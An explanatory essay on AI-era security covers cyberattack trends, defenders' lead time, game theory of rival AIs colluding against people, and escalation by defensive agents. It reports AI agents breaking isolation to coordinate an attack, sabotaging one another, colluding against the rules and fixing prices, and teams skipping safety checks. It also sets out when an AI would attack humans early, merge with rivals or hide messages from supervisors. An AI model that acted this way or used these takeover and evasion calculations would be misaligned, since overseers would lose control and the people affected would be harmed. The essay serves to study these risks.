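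ARTEX, the best-known tool, also shows how hard it is to withdraw software once it is public. It appeared in July 2026, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

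The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect. Earlier in November, officials had said that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So the attacks mostly reached organisations that had left old weaknesses open, such as a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

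This is only partly reassuring, because many organisations have failed to follow basic advice for decades, and AI makes that failure more damaging. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency hopes to change this with "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intruders in real time, FutureScot reports.

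Attackers may also rely less on old weaknesses as models improve. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

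Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, is more hopeful about the same months. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert suggests that the strain on security staff during "Black October", when a series of critical flaws came to light, is a sign that the system is working. Lambert expects the number of newly disclosed flaws to level off, but only after a long time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the world could still be in the phase that favours attack, with the phase that favours defence some way off.

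### How long the defenders' head start lasts

The further open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability, the longer early access to the closed models keeps defenders ahead. Epoch AI's October estimate of this lag was six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), longer than the four-month average it found for general ability in the spring.

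The estimate comes from an index that combines cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

The lag may be getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months for two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai gave defenders a little extra time by letting vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before its release, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

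If open-weight models lag closed ones by six and a half months, defenders have about 195 days. Suppose a developer gets access to a new closed model on the first day, finds a flaw by day 60 and publishes a repair by day 90. If owners then repair half the remaining servers each week, practically none of the 10,000 will still be exposed when an open-weight model can find the same flaw. If the developer gets access only on day 120 and works at the same pace, the repair comes out on day 210, about two weeks after an open-weight model can find the flaw.

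However, the head start protects only flaws that are still secret. A published repair shows where the flaw is and makes it easier to exploit, so GLM 5.3 was able to turn Firefox repairs into attacks even though it trailed the best closed models by half a year. Once the developer in the example publishes the repair on day 90, attackers might need only a day or two. Defenders have the length of the lag to find a flaw and prepare the repair, but how many people are still exposed after publication depends on how quickly they install it.

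Some attackers do not have to wait for open-weight models. A criminal who buys access from an illegal reseller can use a closed model if the provider's safeguards do not block the request. A rogue agent that runs on a leading developer's newest model might be ahead of nearly every defender.

### Biological attacks and persuasion

Computer security has three advantages that other kinds of defence may lack. Owners can replace faulty code, copy the same repair to millions of machines almost for free, and restore a damaged machine from a backup. Garfinkel and Dafoe think their result probably fails for missile defence but may hold for defence against swarms of drones.

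A vaccine is the closest thing to a repair for the human body's weakness to an infection, and designing it may be the quickest step. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. US regulators authorised it eleven months later, after large trials, and vaccinating most adults took many more months. A disease that doubled every week from a single case would reach 8 billion infections in about 33 weeks if nothing slowed it. AI could shorten the design stage further, but that would save only a few days unless trials, manufacturing and vaccination also became faster.

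Searching for every possible weakness in the human immune system is also less promising, because it has no published code and researchers cannot safely test every attack on it. The air filters and germ-killing lamps that Buterin proposes work against many diseases, including unknown ones, which makes them more like Mozilla's locked objects or a formal proof. But they have to be installed beforehand, and they do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

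Biological attackers need materials and laboratory skill, and cannot make thousands of attempts from one computer. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that technologies generally have no built-in balance between attack and defence, and that the results depend mostly on strategy and politics. It treats biotechnology as a partial exception, where some defensive technology looks very promising if people deploy it carefully and on a large enough scale. The main danger is that one successful attack could kill millions of people, so even a balance that favoured defenders might not keep people safe.

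Weaknesses that persuasion exploits are even harder to find and close. There is no fixed list of flaws in human judgment, and a warning about one trick may not protect people from the next. People also differ, so an attacker can try a different argument on each person. A defender cannot directly correct anyone's thinking, and a defensive agent that tried to, by constantly steering its user away from suspect ideas, would itself be a powerful means of persuasion.

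Weaknesses in institutions are easier to fix than weaknesses in people. For example, a company can require a second employee to confirm any large payment by calling a known number, which stops many frauds even if the first employee believes a fake message. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI's advice on AI attacks combines automatic containment for computers with human approval for payments. Such rules protect money better than they protect opinions, because no second person has to confirm a misleading article before a voter believes it.

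### What to measure

The most widely reported numbers cannot show whether defenders are keeping up. An increase in repairs could mean that software is getting safer or that it was less safe than anyone thought. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that counts of published flaws are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies do not have to list the ones they find themselves. Counts of breaches also depend on how many people are attacking. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* makes a similar point about war, where the number of deaths does not measure the balance between offense and defense.

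A direct test would measure Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio at several levels of spending. Researchers could build a copy of a typical hospital's network, give the defenders $100,000 and measure how much an attacker must spend for a 50 percent chance of getting in. They would then repeat the test with $1 million. If the attacker's cost rose from $20,000 to $500,000, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2, and more spending would favour defence. If the cost rose only to $100,000, the ratio would double to 10. Researchers would have to include real delays in installing repairs and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Epoch AI's $1,000 per Firefox version is one of the few public figures of this kind, but it covers only the attacker's side and only flaws whose repairs Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

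Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain in a program by having two models search it separately. Suppose one finds 200 flaws and the other finds 150, including 100 that the first also found. The second model has found half of the flaws the first one found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 300. Together the models have found 250, so about 50 remain. This method underestimates the remainder if both models tend to notice the same easy flaws, so the two should be as different as possible. If the estimated number of remaining flaws in a program like Firefox fell with each round of searching even as the models improved, defenders would have good evidence that they were running out of flaws to repair.

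## Would rival AI systems fight each other or combine?

When two AI models search the same program for flaws, people get an honest count only if both models report what they find. Similarly, having one AI watch another, or relying on rival AIs to hold each other in check, can protect people only if the AIs don't collude against them.

Nobody has seen two powerful AIs with opposed goals choose between fighting and joining forces, so much of the debate rests on game theory. Goldstein's bargaining model shows when two sides should prefer a deal to a war. With several AIs and humanity involved, the outcome also depends on who makes a deal with whom.

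### Why an AI with rivals might attack early

The argument that rival AIs would fight depends on each having a goal that would use all available resources. An AI with the goal of turning all available matter into paperclips would conflict with one that would turn it into pencils, because every pencil uses material that could have become paperclips. Each would threaten the other as much as it threatens people. Even a new version of the same AI would be a rival if its developer had changed its goal.

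Such an AI gains by waiting, because it can gather money and knowledge until it is strong enough to defeat people. But more rivals appear while it waits. Suppose it has a chance P of defeating people, and would then have to win a contest among N equally strong AIs, including itself. Its overall chance of success is

P/N.

In the table, the AI starts with no rivals and a 1 percent chance of defeating people.

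| Years spent waiting | Overall chance if P doubles each year and N grows by half | Overall chance if P grows by half each year and N doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

An AI that gains strength faster than rivals appear should wait until it is certain to defeat people, which takes a little under seven years here, and then attack at once. If rivals appear faster, its chances fall from the first day, so it should attack immediately, even if its odds are poor. The AIs that improve most slowly would therefore attack first, and nearly all of them would fail. Their failed attacks would give people a series of warnings before any AI was strong enough to win.

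Rivals might also help people directly. An AI that was about to win would threaten all the others, so they would have reason to help people stop it, and then to help stop the next leader. An AI could also earn people's trust by reporting a rival's plans. Other tactics would be less welcome, such as sabotaging AI companies, or provoking a rival into a small but deadly attack so that governments would restrict new AI.

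However, an AI that would be satisfied with a tenth of the world's resources could coexist with several others and would have much less reason to hurry. The model also leaves out what an AI would lose if its attack failed. That potential loss would make an attack that was unlikely to succeed less attractive.

### Why rivals might side with each other

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful rivals often combine against weaker parties, even without any loyalty, because they can negotiate more easily with each other. Its example is a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other, and that nation seriously considers it. But its diplomats meet their counterparts from the other nation far more often than they meet the tribe, and the two sides understand each other's history and hints.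 The rival soon works out what the tribe is planning and makes a better offer. The two nations then cheat the tribe together, while still hating each other.

AIs that could exchange thousands of messages while a person read one would have a similar advantage. They might also hide messages in ordinary text or code, where human supervisors would not notice them.

The story explains well how people could lose a three-way negotiation, but frequent talks don't create a common interest. Two AIs that both want everything could negotiate at length without finding a division that either would honour for long. They could agree to defeat people first and fight each other afterwards, but if striking first gives an advantage in that fight, each has reason to betray the other early.

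A reader of the essay objected that some AIs would probably be partly aligned with people. These AIs would tend to form a coalition around human interests, and the misaligned ones would form another in response, rather like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The essay assumes that no AI cares about people at all, so it and the reader disagree mostly about how badly alignment has failed. If even a few strong AIs were partly aligned, they would represent human interests in negotiations with the others.

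### Inspecting code and merging

Human allies have to guess whether the other side will keep its word, but an AI might be able to check by inspecting the other AI's program. Wei Dai argued in 2019 that AIs could go further and merge. Two AIs would jointly build a successor that pursued a combination of their goals, then hand it all their resources. Neither could betray the other later, because neither would have any resources left to fight with.

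If a war between two equally strong AIs would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake, a fair merger would give each of them 50 percent instead of the 40 percent it could expect from fighting. A stronger AI would demand a larger share. If one AI wanted paperclips and the other wanted pencils, they would have to write the agreed division into the merged AI's goals. If the merged AI simply maximised a weighted sum of paperclips and pencils, and both took the same resources to make, it would make only the item with the larger weight.

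Easy merging would also weaken an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves and that the same laws could protect people's property. Wei Dai pointed out that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. People could not easily join the merger, because nobody knows how to write down human values precisely or check that a successor has them.

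Today's AIs are far from being able to do this. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from the billions of learned numbers that make it up. An AI would also have to confirm that the program it had inspected was the one actually running, and that its partner had not hidden a spare copy or a few data centres. Each partner might try to tamper with the successor during construction. The essay on misaligned AGIs acknowledges this last problem but expects superintelligent systems to solve it, so the argument is much stronger for them than for the agents of 2026.

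### When an AI would side with people

Suppose two equally strong AIs each decide in secret whether to side with people or with the other AI. If both side with people, each gets 20 percent of the world's resources. If they side with each other, they have a 90 percent chance of taking everything and dividing it equally, so each gets 45 percent on average. If only one sides with people, it reports the other's plan and gets 30 percent, and people shut the other down.

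| | B sides with people | B sides with A |
|---|---|---|
| A sides with people | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 30, B gets 0 |
| A sides with B | A gets 0, B gets 30 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. Let x be the chance that B sides with A. Let w be what people give each AI if both are loyal, r the reward for reporting a plot, and v what each AI expects from an alliance. A does better by siding with B when

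xv > xr + (1 − x)w.

In the example, A should ally with B only if it is more than 57 percent sure of B. If the reward for reporting is at least as large as the gain from an alliance, A should side with people no matter how sure it is of B.

| Situation | w | r | v | How sure A must be of B before joining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 30 | 45 | More than 57% |
| People keep their promises only half the time | 10 | 15 | 45 | More than 25% |
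| A takeover has a 50% chance of success | 20 | 30 | 25 | It should never join |
| B has a 40% chance of cheating A after a takeover | 20 | 30 | 27 | It should never join |
| The reward for reporting rises to 50 | 20 | 50 | 45 | It should never join |

Good defences help people even if they only lower the chance that a takeover succeeds. Broken promises to AIs make an alliance against people more attractive. Letting AIs inspect each other's code and merge would have the same effect, because one AI could be nearly certain of another and there would be no risk of cheating. A very large reward for reporting plots would discourage them, but it would also encourage false accusations, and paying it would give one AI half of the world's resources.

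Larger plots are harder to keep secret if each AI decides independently whether to report the plot. If each of 20 AIs has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. But copies of one model may all make the same decision, in which case adding more copies hardly raises the chance of a report.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents combining on a large scale. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000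 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

The group formed quickly. Three hours after the first message on the agents' main message board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200. After one agent showed that a break-in was possible, hundreds dropped other work to join. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

The agents also divided the work. Some acted as coordinators and assigned others to separate "lanes". In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from the same coordinator, often through several other agents. Shared files had owners, and an agent could ask the rest to hold or veto a step. When one owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown and took over only after nobody objected.

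These arrangements often broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when none replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who sent a message, but one acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that might end their run. One tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, but apparently agreed to go ahead after another agent replied that the results could "save hundreds". Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already ruined their own chances. At least one agent with a good chance of passing weighed the risk to itself against the benefit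 to the others and called off its experiment.

Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents exploiting the others' work without contributing, and only a few explicit trades. But the records were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, which is a bad sign for plans to have one copy of a model supervise another.

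### Why the attack says little about rivals

The agents at Hugging Face were hardly rivals. Around 95 percent ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. All were taking tests from the same collection, and one agent could pass without making another fail. Many also faced tests that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI. It counted 198 such tests out of 898 and said they accounted for 93 percent of the tests discussed on the message board.

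An agent stuck on an impossible test therefore lost little by sharing what it knew, and could hope for help in return. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting to learn about the program that would score them, and only 21 as expressing a wish to help others or return a favour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. Still, self-interest seems to explain most of the cooperation, though not the sacrifices.

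Sceptics think the agents simply did what their training had rewarded. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 independent systems but mostly means one model running many times. In July, before the detailed reports came out, Live Science quoted an expert named Buckley as saying the models "didn't develop their own agenda".

OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised other ways to communicate, and the training reinforced this behavior. Serious cases, such as agents sharing information they were supposed to keep to themselves, became much more common over one training run.

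Training could even explain the sacrifices if it rewarded agents for a group's total score. Suppose five agents each have a 10 percent chance of solving a task. One gives up its own task to find information that raises the other four agents' chances to 20 percent. The group then solves 0.8 tasks on average instead of 0.5, so a group reward would encourage a sacrifice that individual rewards would discourage. It is unclear whether OpenAI used group rewards. Wijk and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that agents treated requests on the message board as instructions.

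The sceptics are probably right that the agents had no prior plan to combine against people. That makes the case a poor guide to how rivals from different companies would behave, since they would not share the same training. The lack of a plan is less reassuring for copies of one model, because a habit learned in training can do as much damage as a deliberate plan.

The copies did not check each other. Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI. If each of the 1,200 agents had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's real chance must have been far lower than 1 percent, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. Another judged the activity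 malicious and stayed out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies.

### Copies with incompatible goals

Copies of the same model don't always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies did not know about one another at first, and only one version could remain in place.

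With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent first locked the others out and later undid the lockout.

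Having the same weights was therefore not enough to prevent a fight. The agents at Hugging Face could all gain from the same discovery, whereas here one agent's success meant another's failure. The cases differ in other ways, including the developer and the number of agents, but they suggest that compatible goals matter a lot.

The truces were good for people in this setting, because the agents often realised that they had received conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. But agents that are good at ending a fight might also be good at making a deal that excludes people. The experiment cannot show whether they would, because its agents had nothing to gain from such a deal.

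Similar agents can also fail together. When Claude agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, they settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same time. This is a problem for the argument that an AI can trust its copies because they think alike, since thinking alike may lead them to cheat at the same moment.

### Models from different developers

Tan, Olhava and colleagues tested collusion across developers more directly in *More than Independent* (November 2026). They gave copies of AI models a quiz. Each copy had only half of the answers, and the rules forbade sharing them. The copies could write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page.

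Copies of the same model colluded more in larger groups. On average across five models, copies got 17 percent of their missing answers from each other's pages in groups of two and 56 percent in groups of 128. Collusion fell when groups mixed models from different developers. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the same title 30 percent of the time, and two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B did so 64 percent of the time. A Qwen copy and a Gemma copy chose the same title 5.4 percent of the time.

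In a group with equal numbers of both models, a quarter of random pairs are both Qwen, a quarter are both Gemma, and half are mixed. The chance that a random pair chooses the same title is

¼ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.054 + ¼ × 0.64 ≈ 0.26.

The average for the two models in separate groups is 0.47. In the experiment, each model mostly found pages written by its own copies, so a group of four Qwen and four Gemma copies behaved much like two separate groups of four.

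This protection weakened as the groups grew. Evenly mixed groups colluded 15 percentage points less than the average of the two single-model groups when there were four copies, but only 6 points less when there were 16. The protection also depended on the copies having to find each other by guesswork. The agents at Hugging Face could read one another's messages, and a shared message board would make coordination much easier for different models too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that separate training makes silent coordination harder, but it does not test whether rival models would refuse an open offer to collude.

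*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (May 2026) comes closer to testing that by offering competing agents tools for secretly working together. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted every time. In one test, Claude always refused, even when the researchers removed single cues from the offer's wording, but it always accepted once they had removed all of them. A model that refuses an obvious conspiracy may accept the same arrangement when it is described neutrally.

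Private communication can also lead to collusion that nobody suggested. *Colosseum* (2026) found that giving GPT-4.1 mini agents a harmless private channel increased their joint advantage over other agents and the signs of collusion in their behaviour. Larger models tended to do this less. These results are exploratory, with only ten runs per model. Across 19 models, there was no clear link between how much agents seemed to collude in their messages and how much they gained from it, so reading messages may not be enough to catch harmful collusion.

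Agents selling in the same market have a reason to combine at people's expense, because they all earn more if they keep prices high. In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight competing Claude sellers with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched prices to the penny by watching public listings.

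How much sellers collude depends on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) ran 20 markets for each of four model families, with every seller in a market using the same model. Profits were substantially above the competitive level in all 20 Claude markets and 18 of the Gemini markets, but in only 10 of the DeepSeek markets and 6 of the GPT markets. Prices were not always lower when sellers failed to collude. The GPT sellers followed whichever rival had last changed its price, without calculating their profits, and the average price was higher than a monopolist would have charged.

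## Do defensive agents calm the contest or escalate it?

Sellers that automatically follow each other's prices can push prices up even if nobody planned it. Defensive agents that automatically respond to each other could escalate a conflict in much the same way, even if their owners only want protection.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this happens between countries. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but many of the things that make one country safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Two countries that only want to be left alone can therefore frighten each other into an arms race.

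### When defence calms a rivalry

According to Jervis, the danger depends heavily on whether defence is cheaper than attack. Suppose each side can cancel an extra dollar of its rival's spending with 50 cents of its own. If one side adds $100 million, the other adds $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the increases shrink towards zero and total $200 million. If cancelling a dollar cost $1.50, each response would be larger than the last and the increases would never stop.

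It also matters whether outsiders can tell defence from attack. A fort cannot move, so a country that has only forts cannot invade anyone. Weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack. Many other weapons can serve either purpose. Egypt, for example, used anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
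|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell defence from attack | Most dangerous: even peaceful countries have reason to strike first | Some tension, but rivals can often all be safe enough |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful countries need not alarm each other, but aggression may succeed | Safest |

Mistaken beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can be as dangerous as the balance itself. Before 1914, European leaders thought attackers had a large advantage, so they felt pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then made defence far stronger than they had expected.

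Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that a greater advantage for attackers doesn't always make countries worse off. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. A moderate advantage is worse, because countries have to spend heavily on deterrence and the wars that break out are long and destructive. If the same is true of AI agents, defences that only partly catch up with attackers could make the contest consume more resources before they make it safer. But Trager's examples are wars between armies, such as the Napoleonic Wars, which may be a poor guide to fights over computing power.

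### Which defensive agents pass the test

An agent that repairs its owner's software is the least threatening to rivals, because repairing a program doesn't attack anyone. Searching for flaws is more ambiguous, because it produces a list that an attacker could use, and outsiders cannot see what the owner does with it. Publishing repairs promptly is good evidence of peaceful intentions, and it also protects rivals who use the same software.

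Even repairs could cause alarm if two states deter each other by threatening each other's power grids. A state that had secured its own grid could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis described a similar problem with missile defences for cities during the Cold War. The problem is probably less serious for software, since the other state can usually repair its own grid too.

An agent that removes intruders is defensive as long as it stays on its owner's machines. But it needs access to other people's machines to remove a rogue agent that has spread. Anyone who can enter a million computers to delete a program can also install one, and the Welchia worm showed how much harm even a well-meant removal can do. Owners could give permission in advance, but a government is unlikely to give it to a rival's agent.

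An agent that strikes back fails the test, because it needs an attacker's tools and works best by surprise.

A defensive agent that strikes back may also hit the wrong target. In an exercise from *Infinite Potential*, a series run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was reliable evidence of who was behind it. An agent that identified the source correctly 90 percent of the time and retaliated against 1,000 attacks a day would strike the wrong target about 100 times a day.

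Some of those targets might also have agents that strike back. If each strike provokes 0.5 further strikes on average, one strike leads to an average of two in total, counting the first. If each provokes 0.9, the total is ten. If each provokes one or more, the exchange may not end until somebody intervenes.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described this kind of reaction mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as

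dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, which the examples below measure by yearly spending. The numbers k and l represent how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b represent how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The last terms, g and h, represent each side's grievances and are negative if that side is content.

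The arms race is stable only if

ab > kl.

Spending settles only when restraint outweighs reaction. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the first side's eventual spending in that case as (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

Suppose two companies start with no defensive agents, with a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and spending measured in millions of dollars a year. If k = l = 0.5, then kl is 0.25, which is less than ab, and each company's spending settles at $20 million a year. If k = l = 1.5, then kl is 2.25, which is more than ab, and spending grows without limit.

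| Years | Each side's spending, weak reaction (k = l = 0.5) | Each side's spending, strong reaction (k = l = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 million | $13 million |
| 2 | $13 million | $34 million |
| 5 | $18 million | $224 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $2.9 billion |

If agents made every part of the process 100 times faster, the condition for stability would stay the same, though ten years of escalation would take about five weeks. The greater risk is that agents speed up the reaction but not the restraint. If they raised k and l from 0.5 to 1.5 while people still reviewed the budget only once a year, the stable case would become the runaway one.

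Stability is also harder to achieve with more rivals. Smith notes that three countries can be in an unstable race even if each pair would be stable alone. In the weak-reaction example, adding a third identical company makes every company's spending rise by $10 million a year without limit, and adding a fourth produces the figures in the table's runaway column. These results assume that each company responds separately to every rival, but in practice one repair may protect against all of them.

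The equations also allow a race between two contented sides. With g = h = −10 and a strong reaction, spending falls to zero if both sides start below $20 million but grows without limit if both start above it. Richardson thought people often mistook defensiveness for aggression.

The evidence for Richardson's model is weak even for countries, and he did not build it for AI. The model fitted the defence budgets of four European powers from 1909 to 1913 very well, but with only four data points. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable equations of this type, partly because military spending can also grow for domestic reasons. The model fitted India and Pakistan better until about 1997, when the pattern seems to have broken down.

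In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), Richardson called the treatment "a caricature", and elsewhere he said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That is a poor description of most governments but a fair one of an agent with a standing instruction to match its rivals.

### How a defender could make things worse

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in a 2025 essay that a defensive agent might learn to attack. If two states used agents against each other, the defending agent might learn that active defence protected its network better than passive defence. Both sides could then escalate, with consequences beyond the computer networks.

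Badly designed training could encourage this. Suppose a hijacked server at a clinic launches 100 attacks, and an agent blocks 95 percent of them, so five succeed. A second agent blocks the same share but disables the server after ten attacks, so on average only 0.5 succeed. If the developer counts only break-ins, the second agent looks ten times better, even though it shut down the clinic's server. Counting harm to outsiders as well would correct this.

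SIPRI's scenario is hypothetical, but the experiment with shared computing budgets had a similar result. Runs in which agents stopped other people's jobs usually scored higher. SIPRI recommends human oversight and rules for managing escalation. People would have to set these rules beforehand, because they might have no time to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which SIPRI cites, interacting trading programs contributed to a loss of about $1 trillion on the US stock market in 15 minutes.

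States may want automatic retaliation anyway. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a "cyber dead hand" that would strike back if an enemy destroyed a country's leadership or cut it off from the internet. It would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. But a broken cable or a faulty update could also cut a country off and trigger retaliation by mistake. And because rivals keep repairing the flaws the agent would exploit, it might need hidden access to their power and water systems in advance, which would look like preparation for an attack.

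A defender may also need as much computing power as its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell from a chip whether its owner will use it for defence. If two rivals take turns buying enough chips to hold 10 percent more than the other, their holdings grow nearly tenfold in 24 purchases. They would eventually run out of chips to buy, but by then they might have taken chips and electricity that other people needed.

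A hijacked defender is dangerous because of the access its owners gave it. Suppose 10,000 companies each have their own defensive agent, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of being hijacked in a year. On average, 100 companies would be hit each year, and if the hijackings were independent, the number would almost never exceed 150. If one agent with the same 1 percent chance protected all 10,000, the average would still be 100 a year, but a hijacking would hit every company at once, and none could help the others recover. A misaligned defender could do the same damage without an outside attacker, and its owners might not notice, because searching machines and deleting programs is its normal work.

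A defender strong enough to defeat every other agent would end the contest, but everyone would then depend on its goals and on whoever commanded it. Jervis similarly points out that a country that is safe because it is stronger than all the others can also exploit them. Rivals that expected such a defender would have reason to attack before it was ready.

### Why agents in teams check less

Dividing the work among many agents avoids dependence on one, but there may be no agent that checks the whole system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five Claude models. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, and each programmer was responsible for one part of the program.

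The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test group had 28 cases among 100 patients, and it cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one. Catching 95 percent of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445.

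Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task were a poor guide to how its teams would behave on another.

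Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to another agent. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

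Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a written safety specification from the manager. The lead made testing and repair more common. The specification seemed to work mainly by making the other agents more cautious.

None of these teams faced an attacker, and all used Anthropic's models. But a team of defensive agents has a similar problem if each agent watches one part of a network. One agent should be responsible for the whole network and have authority to fix it. That agent would need broad powers inside the network but none outside it, so it wouldn't have to alarm anyone else.

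### Threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects

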